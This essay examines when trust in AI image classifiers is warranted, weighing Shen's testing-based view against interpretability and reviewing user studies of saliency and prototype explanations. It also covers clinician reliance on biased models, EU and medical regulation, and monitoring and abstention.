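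Trust in a system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds a good classifier and an attractive dashboard, and a driver trusts the car because of the dashboard. The driver happens to be right, but the trust is unwarranted, because the driver would have trusted the car just as much with a bad classifier. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If the trust doesn't change, something other than the model's abilities is producing it.

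Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust intrinsic when the model reaches its answers in the way the user thinks it should, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. They call it extrinsic when it comes from the model's past behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Past behaviour warrants trust only if the cases used to evaluate the model resemble those in which people will depend on it.

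### Shen's argument that interpretability is unnecessary

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that extrinsic evidence is enough:

1. To trust a model to keep a contract, a person needs grounds for predicting how it will behave under that contract.
2. Anyone who can run the model at will can get those grounds by testing it.
3. So nobody needs to see how a model works in order to trust it.

Shen also argues that seeing how a model works is not enough to warrant trust. A programmer may trust a ten-line program after reading it, but good practice is to test a large one, and nobody can determine the behaviour of some programs without running them. Shen allows that reading alone can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, but a vision network is not a simple model.

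In Shen's formal version, a contract has three parts: the inputs it covers, the quantities to measure, and the results that count as success. A model's trustworthiness under the contract is then

P(S = 1 | B)

where S = 1 means that the model succeeds and B is all the evidence about its behaviour. Suppose the contract covers daylight pictures from one city and allows the classifier to miss at most 1% of pedestrians. The engineer draws 300 such pictures of pedestrians at random, and the classifier detects everyone. If its true miss rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is fairly strong evidence that it keeps the contract, and she got it without looking inside the network.

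Doctors have long relied on evidence of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. He argues that medical theories are often too uncertain to rely on, so careful trials matter more than explanations. Shen adds that patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand but gradually learn to trust the device.

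A contract can be testable even when the task has no specification, as the comparison with medicine shows. Researchers can count deaths in a drug trial without a theory of how the drug works. Similarly, a hospital can measure a tumour classifier's accuracy without a rule that defines tumours in pixels, because a biopsy can show whether a patient had cancer. For street pictures, developers can measure accuracy against labels from careful people.

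But running a model gives the engineer only its outputs. She also needs pictures that represent the cases the contract covers, and a way to tell which outputs are right. Suppose one street picture in 100,000 shows a wheelchair user with a blanket over their knees. The engineer would have to sample about 30 million pictures to collect 300 such examples. She could stage the pictures instead, but only for cases she has already thought of.

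Shen recognises this difficulty and distinguishes estimation from inference. When the contract is clear and samples are plentiful, the engineer can estimate how well the model keeps it. Otherwise she has to infer this from the model's behaviour on other data, and the inference can fail, as it would have for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network in Indiana. Testing is therefore sufficient for an engineer who already has the right images and labels, but she can't yet have them for next year's streets. Looking inside the network may provide better evidence for the inference, but it doesn't remove the need for it.

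### Judging a model by unwritten standards

Shen concedes that interpretability has advantages when a contract is vague. Someone who sees how a model works may conclude that it is unfair and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates. They can also think up revealing inputs without collecting data. Shen thinks interpretability is especially good at exposing limitations. For example, if a network recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, it will probably fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon.

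This concession covers much of perception, where most of the contract is unwritten. No hospital had a rule against using shoulder position to detect COVID-19, but any radiologist who learned that a network did so would object. That objection can then become a written requirement with a test. Shen warns that using a model's behaviour to define the contract reverses the responsible order, in which engineers state the contract and then build the model to fit it. This is good advice for requirements people can state in advance, but nobody can list every improper cue before seeing what networks learn.

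Unwritten standards are more reliable for rejecting a model than for approving one, because finding a bad cue is often enough to reject it, but finding a good cue doesn't rule out bad ones. According to Jacovi and colleagues, intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning and to find that it matches their expectations. An explanation can match those expectations without being true. Even a true explanation may be incomplete, since a pedestrian classifier that does look for knees may also use the stripes of zebra crossings.

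Users can also be wrong to reject a model. People have no expectations about how a retinal photograph shows a person's sex, so they have nothing to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a user in this position gains no intrinsic trust, however simple the model is. If users reject every model that relies on unfamiliar cues, a hospital could lose one that works.

Shen also lists drawbacks of interpretability. An unfaithful explanation adds a second trust problem, because the user has to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. If a transparent model satisfies a contract less well than an opaque one, it is less trustworthy under that contract, regardless of how people feel about it.

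### How people judge wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how explanations affect users in 19 online studies with 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of a model's prediction, without the species name, and judged whether the prediction was right. The studies covered Grad-CAM and three models with built-in explanations: ProtoPNet; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image patches; and ProtoTree, which checks for a series of prototypes.

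| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust wrong predictions. The table doesn't quite establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Participants might have believed most of a computer's predictions anyway. The gap between the columns is more informative. It is about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet but only 5 for Grad-CAM and 3 for ProtoTree, so the explanations from Grad-CAM and ProtoTree gave people little help in spotting errors.

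In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The heatmaps therefore gave almost no help in the cases where a user would need to overrule the model.

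*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for hiding the similarity values that prototype models use and for asking people to give overly fine ratings. This criticism of the prototype results is fair, though Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays after pilot studies. It doesn't affect the Grad-CAM result.

Participants valued explanations despite gaining little from them. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one, such as driving.

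### Whether clinicians rely on models at the right times

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on clinicians, who might use them better than online volunteers do. Their study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, included deliberately biased models. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians received predictions with explanations and 231 without, and that each reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4% over the baseline when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

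The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that biased models could mislead clinicians even when explanations exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This seriously weakens the hope that people will reject a model when they see it using a bad cue. An engineer with time to compare hundreds of images may still catch the problem this way, but a clinician diagnosing one patient apparently needs more than a highlighted region.

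Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured appropriate reliance directly. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with prototypes. A clinician's reliance counted as appropriate if they moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own, or ignored it when it was worse. Ignoring a better estimate was under-reliance, and moving towards a worse one was over-reliance.

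| Stage | Average error | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days | n/a |
| With the model's estimates | 15.7 days | 65.8% |
| With explanations too | 14.3 days | 69.2% |

The predictions helped the clinicians a lot, but neither of the further improvements with explanations was statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who would benefit. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done best by accepting its answer.

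With ten people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nicolson and colleagues also compared the stages using a statistical test meant for separate groups, which usually makes a change in the same people harder to detect. On the other hand, practice may have improved the results of the last stage. Clinicians also don't normally judge fetal age by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than in their ordinary work.

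Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the wrong prediction in 86% of deliberately misclassified cases. The two studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to prevent automatic agreement, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments.

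The review's results on decision-making look more encouraging, with improvements in 23 of 34 studies. But these results don't always separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. In one of the 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's predictions and to 88.5% with saliency maps as well, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant. In the only live deployment, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues rate most of the 51 studies as at high risk of bias, largely because so few clinicians took part.

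*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* compares AI with explanations to AI without them. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. The review also found studies in which explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, as they should if trust is to be warranted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes another study in which explanations helped clinicians to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Explanations can therefore help clinicians judge when to rely on AI, but each kind needs to be tested with wrong predictions included before anyone assumes that it does.

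### Maps that people say they trust

Many studies instead ask people how much they trust a model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students gradient maps for small pictures of clothing and everyday objects. The maps came from a normally trained network, one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, and a resistant network with an extra layer that smooths its activations. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted the classification based on the explanation.

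| Network | Stated trust | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Resistant | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Resistant with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave higher ratings to networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. Their ratings may still be right, because those networks withstood attacks much better. On the clothing pictures, accuracy under attack was 67.7% for the resistant network and 9.5% for the normal one. The ratings fit a contract about attacks but conflict with one about ordinary use, and the statement participants rated was ambiguous between the two.

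The ratings also don't show whether a map would help people decide when to rely on the network. Participants didn't have to accept or reject predictions, and their answers had no consequences. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because the user faces no risk. A person who can already see that a picture shows a shoe doesn't need the network. In free-text comments, participants praised maps that matched the object and weren't noisy, which suggests that the study mostly measured plausibility.

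### What laws and regulators require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy, its known risks and any capabilities that help explain its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much. These provisions do not clearly require an account of a network's internal features.

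These duties don't apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, and most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly.

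The oversight duty depends on people being able to notice when a system is wrong, and the clinical studies give reason to doubt that they can. A warning may sometimes help more than an explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings about the AI's errors made participants less likely to adopt its bias.

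In medical imaging, Jabbour and colleagues note that recent regulatory guidance has called for explanations to reduce the harm from model errors, although nobody had established that explanations do so. American, Canadian and British regulators jointly published more cautious principles in 2024, which ask developers to communicate a device's intended use and performance, and to describe its logic when that information is available. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* similarly recommends treating heatmaps as support for a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

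Some laws require explanations for purposes other than predicting a model's behaviour. Shen cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender that refuses credit to state the main factors in its decision. The applicant can then correct a mistake or challenge the decision. Applicants would still need these explanations if the lending model were perfectly accurate, so Shen's argument about trust doesn't count against such laws.

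Developers of automated vehicles commonly prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, takes this approach and largely lets developers choose their evidence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. A developer could meet either without explaining the classifier, but an explanation might support part of the argument, such as the claim that detection doesn't depend on zebra crossings. It might also let developers use some of the code-inspection methods in ISO 26262, most of which Salay and Czarnecki judged unusable on a model that people can't read.

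### Testing, monitoring and abstention

Stress tests provide the most direct evidence of whether a system meets a named requirement, such as ignoring the colour of a coat. An explanation of the network gives less direct evidence. Explanations are more useful earlier, for deciding what to test, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used their saliency maps. A misleading map does little harm at this stage, because the test will usually expose the error.

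Monitoring a system in use covers cases that no tester imagined. Jacovi and colleagues regard data from real use as the most representative kind, though nobody controls which cases it contains and the right answers may be missing. A hospital can often compare a network's output with a patient's later diagnosis. But if a car misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb, it may keep no record of the mistake unless another sensor detected the person. Monitoring also finds faults only after the system has exposed people to them.

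A model can instead abstain, passing doubtful cases to a person or a more cautious rule. Suppose the pedestrian classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 pictures, and 12 of them are among the 50 pictures with the least decisive scores. If it abstains on those 50, it makes 8 errors on the other 950, and its error rate falls from 2% to about 0.8%. Abstaining works for dim and distant figures if the network's scores reflect its uncertainty about them, but it works badly when the network relies on a shortcut. For example, a network that recognises camels by the sand may classify a camel on grass as a cow with high confidence.

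An explanation could help a reviewer catch some of these confident errors by showing that the network had relied on the grass. The reviewer would still have to notice the problem, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study mostly failed to notice when a model relied on equally irrelevant cues. In a moving car, the reviewer would also have very little time. In Tempe, the system alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the impact.
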